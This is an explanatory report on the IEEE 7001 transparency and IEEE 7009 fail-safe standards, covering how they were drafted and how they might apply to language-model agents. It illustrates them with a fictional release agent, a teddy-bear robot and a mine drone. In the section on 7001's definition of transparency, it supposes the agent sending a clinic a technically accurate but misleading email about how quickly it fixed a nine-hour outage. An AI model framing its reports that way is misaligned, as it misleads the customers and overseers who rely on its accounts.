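# IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009: transparency and fail-safe standards applied to AI agents

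## Background on IEEE standards and language-model agents

IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 are technical standards for autonomous systems, which can make their own decisions in response to input, with varying amounts of human intervention. IEEE 7001 covers transparency, or how well people can find out why a system did what it did. IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design, or how a system keeps harm within acceptable limits when it fails. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 7001 in 2022 and IEEE 7009 in 2024.

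IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 were drafted largely with robots and vehicles in mind. Companies now also run language-model agents, which combine a language model with some ordinary software to read files, run commands and send messages with little supervision. Whether the two standards can govern these agents depends partly on their wording and partly on engineering, since the wording of a requirement can cover an agent even if nobody knows how to meet it.

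### What a voluntary standard is

A technical standard is a published document that specifies how to build, test or describe something, so that a buyer or an inspector can check the result against the text. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) produces IEEE's standards. The *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual* describes IEEE SA's mission as "voluntary consensus standardization". No company has to follow an IEEE standard merely because it exists.

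A regulator or purchaser can make a standard binding by requiring compliance as a condition of operating, selling or bidding, and a law can do so by referring to a particular edition, according to IACET (2026), an accreditation body for continuing education. US federal policy encourages agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in place of government ones where practical. However, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) notes that regulators never use many existing standards, and that most standards at the time contained little or nothing about autonomy.

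IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* distinguishes the three main kinds of IEEE document by how binding they are. Standards contain mandatory requirements, recommended practices set out what IEEE prefers, and guides describe alternative approaches without clearly recommending one. The word "shall" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation. If a standard contained the sentence "the system shall record every command it sends", a system that skipped one command would not conform. With "should" in place of "shall", a designer could leave out the recording and the system could still conform. Notes, footnotes and some annexes are not binding even in a standard, and IEEE SA does not allow "shall" in them.

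Both 7001 and 7009 are standards in this strict sense. Their requirements are mandatory only for those who want to claim conformity.

### How IEEE makes one

A new standard begins with a project authorization request (PAR), a short form giving the title, scope and need. A standards committee, usually from one of IEEE's technical societies, sponsors the request, and the IEEE SA Standards Board approves or rejects it. An approved project has a P before its number until it becomes a standard, as when P7001 became IEEE 7001. P7009.1, which concerns interventions when a system behaves anomalously, is still a project. The board approved it in November 2024, according to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* page.

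A working group then writes the draft in meetings open to all interested parties. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022), drafting usually takes six months to more than three years, and balloting another six months to a year or more. The authorization lapses after four years unless the sponsor obtains an extension.

A separate balloting group votes on each draft. Anyone with an interest can join by being an IEEE SA member or paying a fee, but no single category of interest, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group. Under the *Standards Board Operations Manual*, at least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. A no vote counts only if the voter gives reasons. If 30% or more of the returned ballots are abstentions, the ballot is invalid. In a group of 100, if 75 people return ballots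 and 10 of them abstain, 49 approvals are enough.

The drafters must consider every comment and try to resolve each reasoned no vote. Substantive changes and unresolved objections go back to the whole group for another round. Meanwhile, anyone can comment without voting during a 60-day public review. Once the draft has 75% approval, it goes to a review committee and the Standards Board with any unresolved objections. On approval, IEEE publishes the standard, which then stays active for ten years.

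All this measures agreement among the participants and does not test a draft on real products. IEEE has a trial-use category, lasting at most three years, for technologies so new that the concepts are still developing, but the sponsors of P7009 chose full use.

The 2017 project request for IEEE 7009, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, listed about 30 expected active participants, a first ballot in December 2018 and a finished draft in October 2019. The board approved the standard in May 2024, about four and a half years after the draft was due. Language models had come into wide public use in the meantime. The 2017 scope does not mention them, and IEEE kept most of the scope's wording for the abstract of the published standard.

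### The 2016 ethics initiative and the P7000 series

The two standards came out of the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems, which IEEE SA launched in April 2016. Its committees were to supply ideas for standards, according to the launch release, *IEEE Standards Association Introduces Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations*. The initiative's other main product was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations. More than 100 experts wrote the first version, which appeared in December 2016.

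The first resulting standards project was P7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design, as IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE-CS Sponsors IEEE and IEEE-SA's New Project Defining Model Processes* (2016) reported in September. P7001 followed within three months. An early IEEE background paper lists eleven projects, P7000 to P7010, on subjects including children's data, algorithmic bias and "nudging" by robots. IEEE announced P7009 in November 2017, together with the projects on nudging and wellbeing metrics, in a release preserved as Intellectual Property Watch's *New Standards Projects At IEEE On Ethics Of Autonomous And Intelligent Systems* (2017).

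The initiative supplied the ideas, but ordinary IEEE committees from different fields of engineering sponsored the work. The dates and sponsors below come from the standards' official pages, IEEE (2022) for 7001 and IEEE (2024) for 7009.

| | IEEE 7001-2021 | IEEE 7009-2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project approval | 7 December 2016 | 15 June 2017 |
| Board approval | 8 December 2021 | 20 May 2024 |
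| Publication | 4 March 2022 | 5 July 2024 |
| Lead committee | Intelligent Transportation Systems (Vehicular Technology Society) | Reliability Society Standards Committee |
| Joint sponsor | Robotics and Automation Society | Computer Society's software and systems engineering standards committee |
| Working group chair | Alan Winfield | Kenneth Wallace |

The examples in papers about the two standards suggest that the drafters had physical machines in mind, though the evidence is thinner for 7009. For 7001, the initiative's background paper gives as examples an event data recorder in a self-driving car and data from a device's sensors. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) presented the draft in *IEEE P7001* and worked through the examples of a robot teddy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an article promoting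 the finished standard, opens with vacuum cleaners, material-handling systems, surgical tools and driverless vehicles. For 7009, the abstract of *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*, a paper about the draft, attributes failures to the stresses of the operating environment, a system's inadequate models of that environment, and component wear.

It is fair to say that 7001 was written with robots in mind, but its stated scope is wider than its examples and includes software. Winfield and colleagues list chatbots, loan recommendation systems and medical diagnosis software among the systems it covers, and the teddy bear example also contained a chatbot. The scope text reproduced in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* covers "both physical and non-physical systems". The working group also tried to allow for near-term and some medium-term advances in AI, and left possible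 long-term advances, such as artificial general intelligence, to later revisions.

### The parts of a language-model agent

Software agents are an older idea than language models. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues defined an autonomous software agent as one that can decide or act independently while balancing pursuing its objectives with responding to changes around it. A language-model agent fits that definition and differs from earlier agents mostly in how it reaches its decisions.

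A language-model agent is built around a model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model on its own changes nothing outside itself. An operator turns it into an agent by adding instructions and tools. The instructions are text describing the job and its rules. The tools are functions in ordinary code that do things like open a file or send an email, and they do roughly what sensors and motors do for a robot.

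A control loop connects the two. It is often quite a short program, and it works like this:

1. The loop sends the model the instructions, a description of each tool, the task, and the history of the run so far.
2. The model returns text, which is either a final answer or a request, in a fixed format, to call a particular tool with particular inputs.
3. If the permissions allow the call, the loop runs the tool.
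4. The loop adds the result to the history and goes back to the first step, until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

In the first step, the model's entire input is a single stream of text. It contains the operator's rules and whatever a tool has just fetched, including text written by strangers.

Permissions are the accounts, passwords and access rules that determine what a tool call can reach. A model may ignore an instruction such as "Do not touch the billing database", but withholding the database password makes the database harder to reach whatever the model writes.

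An agent needs memory because the model usually retains nothing between calls. Within a run, the loop resends the history with each call. To keep information for longer, the agent writes notes to a file or database and reads them back later. The log records the model's outputs, the tool calls, the results and the times, so that people can inspect the run afterwards. An agent can work without a log, so someone has to decide to keep one and choose what goes in it.

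These parts can come from different suppliers. A company may rent the model from its developer, get the loop from a software vendor and set the permissions itself.

### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents now do ordinary office and software work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's page on one of its 2026 models, lists uses including filling in online forms, updating customer records, drafting summaries in a user's email, and installing, testing and troubleshooting software. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks done by operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

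METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something slightly different, the 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, using figures from the news site The Information, that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

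An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Models are also weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Many real jobs mix both kinds of work. For example, it is easy to check whether a code change passes its tests, but much harder to check whether it is wise to ship the change tonight or what to tell the customers.

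### The release agent

This report uses one fictional example throughout. A company that sells scheduling software to clinics runs a release agent, which reads bug reports, edits the code, runs the tests, deploys the new version to production (the live system that customers use) and emails affected customers.

| Part | In the release agent |
| --- | --- |
| Model | A general-purpose language model that the company rents from an AI developer |
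| Instructions | Two pages by the company's engineers on which bugs to fix, when to deploy and how to write to customers |
| Control loop | A vendor's program, which starts a run whenever a new bug report arrives |
| Tools | Functions to read reports, edit files, run tests, deploy a version and send email |
| Permissions | Read access to bug reports and customers' email addresses; write access to one code repository; the right to deploy to production and to send mail from the support address |
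| Memory | A file of notes on past bugs and fixes, which the agent reads at the start of each run and can edit |
| Log | A timed record of the model's outputs, every tool call and every result |

Customers write the bug reports in free text. The agent has no access to payment data and cannot change its own permissions. No one has to approve a deployment or an email before it goes out, but the engineer on duty can stop the control loop or revoke the agent's credentials at any time.

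## How IEEE 7001 measures transparency

IEEE 7001 measures transparency by degree, and separately for each of five groups of people who may need to understand a system. Each group has its own scale, from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5. A company can use the scales to grade an existing system or set targets for a new one.

Winfield and colleagues described the draft in July 2021, five months before the board approved it, and the drafters later changed some of the wording. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), a study of how designers react to the standard, quotes an August 2021 draft and reports no significant differences between that draft and the published standard on the points studied.

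### What counts as transparency

The July draft defined transparency as a transfer of information "from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder", meaning a person in one of the five groups. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of "some action, decision or behavior", and presented at a level of detail and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder.

The words "or its designers" allow the information to come from people and documents as well as from the machine. Winfield and colleagues mention records of development decisions and interactive manuals. They included designers because an AI system is always part of a larger arrangement of people and technology, and its designers share responsibility for informing others about it.

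"Honest" rules out information that is false or deceptive. By August the drafters had changed the word to "truthful" and added a warning against statements that are technically true but framed so that people misunderstand them. Suppose the release agent breaks a clinic's booking page for nine hours, then emails the clinic that it fixed the fault within four minutes of finding it. The warning could apply to that email even if the email is accurate. However, the warning uses "should", so it is only a recommendation.

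The word "causes" means that the information must help explain why the system did something. If the release agent deployed a new version at 2:14 a.m., a log entry for the deployment records what happened, but explaining why takes further information, such as an entry showing that the tests had passed and that the instructions allowed deployments at night. Because the information only has to be "relevant to" the causes, the definition doesn't require a complete causal account. It also doesn't specify how to check that the stated causes were the real ones.

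IEEE states a more ambitious purpose for the published standard, based on the general principle that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. The principle comes from *Ethically Aligned Design*, which recommended that the basis of any particular decision always be "discoverable". IEEE set up the working group in response.

The draft defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making, so it is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. Giving a safety certifier the source code makes a system more transparent but no more explainable. A robot becomes both more transparent and more explainable if it tells its owner "I stopped because something was in my way." Winfield and colleagues add that an explanation doesn't necessarily make a system's actions completely transparent.

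### The five stakeholder groups

Designers, manufacturers, operators and maintainers are the ones who apply the standard. The stakeholders are the people who are supposed to benefit.

Users need to know what the system is doing and why, so that they trust it about as much as it deserves. In an example from Winfield and colleagues, a person living with a care robot might ask it "what would you do if I fell down?" and gradually learn to predict its behavior.

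The wider public and bystanders need enough understanding to share streets and workplaces with these systems and to debate which ones to allow. Much of that understanding has to come from good journalism and public events, which product designers can't supply, so the levels for this group are narrower. They start from the "Turing Red Flag law", which Walsh proposed in 2016. Under this rule, an autonomous system should be unlikely to be mistaken for anything else and should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about data collection, since a system's sensors may well record passers-by.

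Safety certifiers need evidence of verification (whether the system works correctly) and validation (whether it is the right system for the job). At the lowest level, they get documents describing how the manufacturer did both, including a technical specification. At higher levels, they may need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests. For systems that learn, this includes what the training data contains and where it came from.

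Accident investigators need to know what happened before and during an accident and, ideally, how the system was making decisions at the time. The model is aviation, where investigators use flight data recorders to reconstruct crashes.

Lawyers and expert witnesses use the information given to the other groups, and they especially need to interpret investigators' findings. They may also want to know about the company, such as whether it is certified under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management.

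All five groups consist of people. IEEE's scope text excludes the transparency of one system to another but includes how subsystems interact within a single system. The scope also covers the data used to train a system and the engineering process behind it.

### How the working group set the levels

The working group first had to decide how to test for transparency, which isn't a physical quantity like energy consumption. According to Winfield and colleagues, the group solved this by noticing that the results of transparency vary in ways people can observe. For example, an investigator may be unable to discover what led up to an accident, or may be able to produce a very detailed timeline. The group could then set thresholds between the extremes. It settled on five levels above zero as a compromise, with enough steps to be useful but few enough that people can tell neighbouring steps apart.

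The group designed the scale to go beyond what good systems already did, because the P7000 standards deal with ethical concerns and already go well beyond what standards traditionally cover. If it had only described existing good practice, most well-designed systems of 2021 would have scored highly. Level 1 describes something one would expect to find in a well-designed system of the time, or could easily add. The higher levels are progressively more demanding, and some depended on unfinished research.

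The wording of the user levels changed over time. Winfield and colleagues gave a shortened version that covers only robots, while the August draft, as Schor and colleagues quote it, covers all autonomous systems.

| Level | Users: July 2021, robots only | Users: August 2021, all systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | Barely any, or none |
| 1 | A user manual setting out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation |
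| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's previous action in displayed or spoken text | A way to get a brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A way to get a brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation |
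| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The biggest change is at level 5, which had no definition in July. Most of the other changes replace a robot feature with one that software could also provide.

The user levels are not cumulative. A designer can provide the interactive guide of level 2 without the manual of level 1, and a robot that answers "why?" questions might come with no instructions at all. An assessor therefore has to list every level the system meets rather than only the highest.

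For accident investigators the levels are cumulative, so a single number is enough. These are again the shortened July definitions for robots.

| Level | Accident investigators |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator (motor) outputs, with dates and times |
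| 3 | As level 2, but the log follows an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | As level 3, and the log also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | As level 4, and the designers give investigators tools to visualise the log |

Winfield and colleagues thought the log required for level 2 would be technically easy to add, though few robots had one. Level 3 was harder because there was no logging standard for robots in general, only a closed one for cars. Level 4 requires access to the inside of the robot's control system, which manufacturers don't normally expose to outside software.

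The next year, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposed a draft logging standard that could fill part of the gap. The recorder it describes stores timed records of what a robot senses, does and decides, and overwrites the oldest records when its storage is full. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft format requires times and a checksum (a number for detecting corrupted data) in each operational record, but nearly everything else is optional, including the field for a decision and its reason. A manufacturer that followed the format without logging any decisions would still fall short of level 3.

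The same recorder could help with user level 3, since a robot could check its own log to answer "why did you just do that?" The drafters note in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot's controller would be reading from the recorder.

### The yes-or-no test

Each level is a requirement, and the assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has the property it describes. The assessor gives no partial credit and does not score quality. This makes results easy to compare, but the method works only if people can tell whether a system meets the description.

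Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021. They showed each interviewee one of two scenarios from the annexes of IEEE 7001, along with user level 1, 2 or 3. The standard recommends all three levels for both scenarios. In one scenario, a video website has to explain its content moderation to the people who upload videos. In the other, a lender has to explain credit scores to applicants. Four interviewees found the level they were shown appropriate, eleven found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate.

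Over half of the interviewees thought the levels contained too little information to build from. A software engineer with 30 years' experience considered how to judge whether a system provided "accessible information" and concluded, "Nope, can't answer that question". The engineer also imagined that a malicious colleague could follow the specification to the letter and still choose, from three or four reasons for refusing a loan, the one most likely to offend the applicant. Others objected to the timing or usefulness of the explanations. A video maker would rather know the rules before spending days on a video, and a rejected applicant wants to know what to do next.

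IEEE 7001 explicitly leaves out design advice, so it is unfair to criticize it for not explaining how to build these features. But the standard is meant to make transparency testable, so it is a real problem if an experienced engineer can't tell whether a system meets level 1.

The survey also casts some doubt on the August draft's description of each successive level as typically harder than the last. Half of the designers who answered called level 2 difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. Level 5 was the hardest, with 26 of 32 calling it difficult. The sample was small, mostly European and influenced by the lead author's networks, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

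Another gap concerns the content of explanations. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) provides a checklist that covers explainability in more detail than 7001 does. It includes questions, with no equivalent in 7001's scoresheet, about how reliable a system's explanations are and what its makers did to ensure this. 7001 requires information to be truthful, which would seem to rule out invented explanations, but at user level 3 the assessor only has to establish that the system provides explanations. The checklist also covers how well the system works, how confident it was in a decision, and "why not?" questions.

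### Assessing an existing system: RoboTED

The standard has two processes for applying the levels. A System Transparency Assessment (STA) records which levels an existing system reaches for each group. A System Transparency Specification (STS) sets the levels a planned system must reach and gives the reasons for them. Winfield and colleagues illustrated each process with a fictional product.

The product assessed in the STA is RoboTED, a teddy bear that connects to the internet over Wi-Fi and talks to children through a chatbot. It recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, and it can shuffle and crawl. Winfield and Winkle had already assessed the bear's ethical risks in 2020. They worried that a child might become addicted to it or believe that it cared about them, and that children and parents might trust it too much. They also worried that hackers might get into it and that people might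 trip over it. The bear kept no record of events, so an accident would be almost impossible to investigate. One of their recommendations was to add a data recorder, and the STA assumes that the manufacturer did so.

| Stakeholder group | Level reached | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents covers use, the psychological risks, hacking and the deletion of personal data (level 1); parents and children also get an interactive online guide (level 2) |
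| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes from sleep |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | The bear has a certificate under EN 62115, a safety standard for electric toys, and certifiers can see descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Accident investigators | 2 | The bear keeps a log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The ethical risk assessment is available to them |

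The recorder makes a large difference to this result. Without it, the investigators' level would presumably have been 0.

The assessment also shows where the bear falls short. It reaches only level 1 for the public, even though it has cameras for eyes. Judging by the second example, level 2 would require visible cues to where the sensors are and public information about what data the bear stores. The bear can hold a conversation but has no function for explaining what it just did, so it doesn't reach level 3 for users. An STA gives parents, retailers and regulators information they can use to argue about whether these limits are acceptable in a children's toy, but it doesn't include a judgment on that question.

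### Specifying a new system: nextVac

The second example is a company, nextVac, that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a new model to hospitals, clinics and care homes. It starts by visiting such places and talking to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then writes an STS, followed by a first product specification. After that it assesses the ethical risks of the design, and it repeats the process until it has a specification that is feasible, suits its customers and deals with the risks. These are the levels it chooses:

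| Stakeholder group | Level required | Reasons and means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 1 and 2 | Cleaning staff and managers need a full manual on use and maintenance (level 1) and an interactive online guide (level 2) |
| General public | 1 and 2 | The robot is obviously a machine and shows what it is doing with lights and sounds (level 1); people can see where its sensors are and find out what data it stores (level 2) |
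| Safety certifiers | 3 | The robot will have certificates under relevant safety standards, and certifiers will get descriptions of the system and its validation (level 2) and a simulation of the robot (level 3) |
| Accident investigators | 3 | The robot will log its high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | The company has an ISO 9001 certificate (level 1), will assess ethical risks (level 2), has processes for ethical governance (level 3) and keeps complete audit trails of all this (level 4) |

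The company also has to explain why it did not choose a higher level for some groups. The robot has only a few behaviours, and its lights and sounds indicate which one it is carrying out, so users don't need "why?" and "what if?" functions. Investigators don't need a log of reasons because the behaviours are so few and the robot doesn't learn. Winfield and colleagues note the value of asking explicitly why a system doesn't need the higher levels. Once a designer has written down the reason, others can challenge it.

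Both reasons depend on the robot being simple. They would be much weaker for a machine with many possible behaviours, or one whose behaviour changed as it learned.

Investigator level 3 requires a log that follows an existing standard, but the same paper notes that robots in general had no such standard. The published outline doesn't name the standard nextVac would use. A real company in that position would have had to adopt something like the 2022 draft for social robots or borrow a format from another industry.

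### What compliance means

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches at least level 1 for at least one group, a requirement that is very easy to meet. A suitable user manual is enough to reach level 1 for users, and Winfield and colleagues expected practically every robot on the market to have one already. A chatbot that introduced itself as a chatbot might also comply by reaching level 1 for the public, even if it kept no log and nobody could explain its answers.

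Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that stating only "system x is compliant with P7001" would be misleading. A correct description gives the result for every group. For RoboTED, that means levels 1 and 2 for users, 1 for the public, and 2 for each of the remaining three groups. A buyer who sees only the word "compliant" can't distinguish RoboTED from a product that provides only a manual. The levels for different groups are independent, so the buyer can't infer from a good result for certifiers what an investigator would find after an accident.

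The minimum could still be adequate for a harmless product with a narrow use. The draft points designers to an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a system needs. The assessment could follow BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Assessors list the ways the system could harm people, including psychological harm and loss of privacy, and designers choose levels to match those risks. A vehicle's autopilot would normally need higher levels than a system that recommends music. Winfield and colleagues give no formula for turning risks into levels, so two careful companies could choose different levels for similar products. Their only firm guideline is that a system that can't reach level 1 for any group is unlikely to be transparent enough.

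### Limits that the drafters acknowledged

Winfield and colleagues believed that IEEE 7001 was the first attempt at a standard on transparency. They acknowledged that the working group sometimes found it hard to foresee what people in a stakeholder group would want transparency for, which made it difficult to decide what to require or how to measure it. For example, a lawyer settling an insurance claim and a lawyer defending a manufacturer may want different information from the same log.

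The group also disagreed about whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an explanation that puts the events in context. A complete log can still mean nothing to most readers. An explanation is easier to follow, but the system has to interpret events to produce it, which can introduce errors or bias. Explanations can also make people overconfident in a system. The levels don't really resolve this disagreement. They mostly provide explanations for users and records for investigators.

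Neural networks make the problem worse. Someone can inspect every part of a neural network and still not understand its emergent behaviour, and the drafters left open whether such a system counts as transparent. They thought neural networks were a challenge for explainability, though not necessarily for transparency in general. They also acknowledged that user levels 3 and 4, and the higher certifier levels for systems that learn, required techniques that were not ready for routine use. They argued that an assessment is still worth doing, especially if it exposes gaps in a machine-learning system. That seems right for an STA, which only describes the system as it is. The argument is less helpful to a company writing an STS, because the company may have to promise a feature that nobody knows how to build.

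Transparency can also conflict with security and privacy. Keeping a system's workings secret is often a first line of defence against attackers, and an explanation from RoboTED might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. To address these conflicts, the drafters propose using the ethical risk assessment to help choose levels and tying each STA and STS closely to established information-security standards. One of the standard's scenarios, about medical decision-support software, includes a check that the system encrypts patient data and shows it only to a limited list of providers. A system can be transparent about such protections by disclosing its methods without revealing the data.

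Finally, the definitions had to be general enough for every autonomous system and precise enough for a yes-or-no answer. The drafters therefore made 7001 an "umbrella" standard. Later standards (7001.1, 7001.2 and so on) would define the levels more exactly for particular fields, such as autonomous vehicles or healthcare. IEEE's page for the standard lists no active projects for the working group that wrote it.

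## What IEEE 7009 asks of fail-safe design

IEEE 7009 is about designing a system to do little harm when it goes wrong, while IEEE 7001 helps people find out why it went wrong. The vocabulary of IEEE 7009 comes from safety engineering, which gives precise meanings to several everyday words.

### Faults, hazards and risk

A drone that inspects underground mines illustrates most of these terms. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes ASUMI, a project to make such a drone safe. GPS doesn't work in a mine and the drone may lose its signal, so the engineers concentrated on a fallback in which the drone retraces its path and lands if something fails.

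If a programmer mistypes a number in the code that estimates a drone's position, the slip is an error and the wrong number is a fault. The fault may have no effect for months, until the drone enters an unusually wide tunnel and loses track of its position. This loss is a failure because the drone can no longer perform a required function within its specified limits. These definitions come from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary for software engineering, as summarised in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026). Other standards use the same words somewhat differently.

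Harm is injury or damage, and a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a lost drone flying near workers. ASUMI's engineers worried that the drone could hit people or equipment and, in the worst case, cause a fire or explosion.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, according to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety terminology. A safe system can therefore still hurt someone. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), a study of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, also uses "safe" to mean that the risk is under control, even though the hazard remains.

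Some made-up numbers show how a fallback changes the risk. Suppose the drone gets lost on 1 flight in 1,000, and a lost drone with no fallback injures someone 1 time in 10. The risk of injury is then 1 in 10,000 flights. If the fallback works 99 times out of 100, the risk drops to 1 in a million flights. Someone has to decide whether this remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable. That depends partly on the alternative, since sending a person into the tunnel is also risky.

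The arithmetic is correct only if whatever got the drone lost doesn't also disable the fallback. If both depend on the same camera, one dirty lens could disable both, and the risk could be nearly as high as with no fallback. ASUMI's engineers analyzed dependent failures to look for problems like this.

Risk estimates can also be wrong because nobody foresaw how bad an accident could be. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the LHC caused extensive damage and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. According to Sakharov, the flow of helium was much larger than in the worst accident that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. CERN then revised that scenario and its protective measures.

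### Safe states

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and stay in without unacceptable risk of harm. For the drone, this usually means sitting on the ground with its rotors off. Designers also have to make the route to that state safe, because cutting the power in mid-air would bring the drone to the ground but might drop it on someone.

Sakharov expresses this mathematically. Let *X*(*t*) be a list of everything relevant about the LHC at time *t*, such as the beam energy, the magnet currents, the temperature and whether people are in the tunnel. The physically possible values of *X* that are safe form a set, Ω<sub>safe</sub>. *X*(*t*) must stay in Ω<sub>safe</sub> at all times, including while the machine moves from one operating state to another.

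The Large Hadron Collider's magnets show why the route to a safe state matters. A magnet circuit stores energy equal to ½*LI*², where *L* is the circuit's inductance and *I* is the current, so it holds four times as much energy at full current as at half current. The protection system has to extract this energy in a controlled way, because pressing a stop button doesn't make it disappear.

When something fails, a system can stop, continue with reduced performance, or carry on as normal using a backup. The mine drone could in principle do any of these.

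| Response | What the drone does | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop safely | Lands at once and switches off its rotors | The inspection ends, and someone may have to fetch the drone |
| Degrade | Flies home slowly using its remaining sensors | It stays in the air with less information than usual |
| Continue despite the fault | Switches to a second position sensor and finishes the job | The second sensor adds weight and cost, and may share the flaw of the first |

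Engineers sometimes use "fail-safe" only for systems that stop, and call systems that continue "fault-tolerant" or "fail-operational". In this report, a fail-safe mechanism is any part of a design that keeps harm within acceptable limits when the system fails or behaves anomalously, so it could use any of the three responses.

Stopping works best for a system that remains safe when it takes no action, a property Farrell and colleagues call passive safety. A drone has passive safety on the ground but not in flight. An airliner over the ocean can't stop, so its designers have to make sure it can keep flying despite a fault. The safe state is less obvious for the release agent, which could stop halfway through a deployment.

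### What the published standard covers

IEEE 7009 is 45 pages long and available free through the IEEE GET Program. The outline below is based on IEEE's abstract and indexing and the working group's accounts, not on the standard's individual clauses.

The abstract describes the standard as a technical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Kenneth Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *A Brief Introduction to the Evidence Base*. IEEE wants the mechanisms to be robust, transparent and accountable. It intends the standard mainly for developers, but also for users and regulators.

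The library record from IEEE (2024) lists index terms including "anomalous behavior", "onset of behavior", "hazardous situations", "residual risk" and "responsible stakeholder". A reasonable guess is that the standard calls for designers to notice when a system starts to behave anomalously and keep the resulting risk acceptable, and that it makes particular parties responsible for this. But index terms are weak evidence, and some of the others, such as "integrable" and "tolerance factor", are odd enough that a computer probably chose them. The terms also don't show how the standard divides the work between, say, the drone's manufacturer and the mine's operator.

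### Anomalous behaviour without a broken part

Anomalous behaviour is a broader idea than failure due to a fault. It is behaviour that departs from what people intended or expected, whether or not a component has broken. For example, *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*, the working group's 2021 paper, mentions inadequate models of the environment, which hardware maintenance will not fix.

Farrell and colleagues give the example of a car's vision system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. The car may brake unnecessarily even though the camera works and the software runs as written. They also point out that similar mistakes can have very different consequences. Mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign is far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign.

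Car makers already have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for this kind of problem. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* explains that it covers unreasonable risk from a system's limitations or foreseeable misuse, even if nothing has failed.

### Detecting anomalies and acting on them

The literature that the 7009 working group collected includes surveys of several ways to detect anomalies. One is to compare the system with a model of how it should behave. If the drone's rotors are spinning fast enough to make it climb but it is sinking, something is wrong. This method requires an accurate model, which is hard to build for a complicated environment.

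A second method is to learn what normal operation looks like from data and flag anything unusual. It doesn't need a detailed physical model, but it can flag harmless behaviour and miss dangerous behaviour. A drone may produce unusual readings in a newly dug tunnel while flying safely, or normal readings while flying steadily towards a worker.

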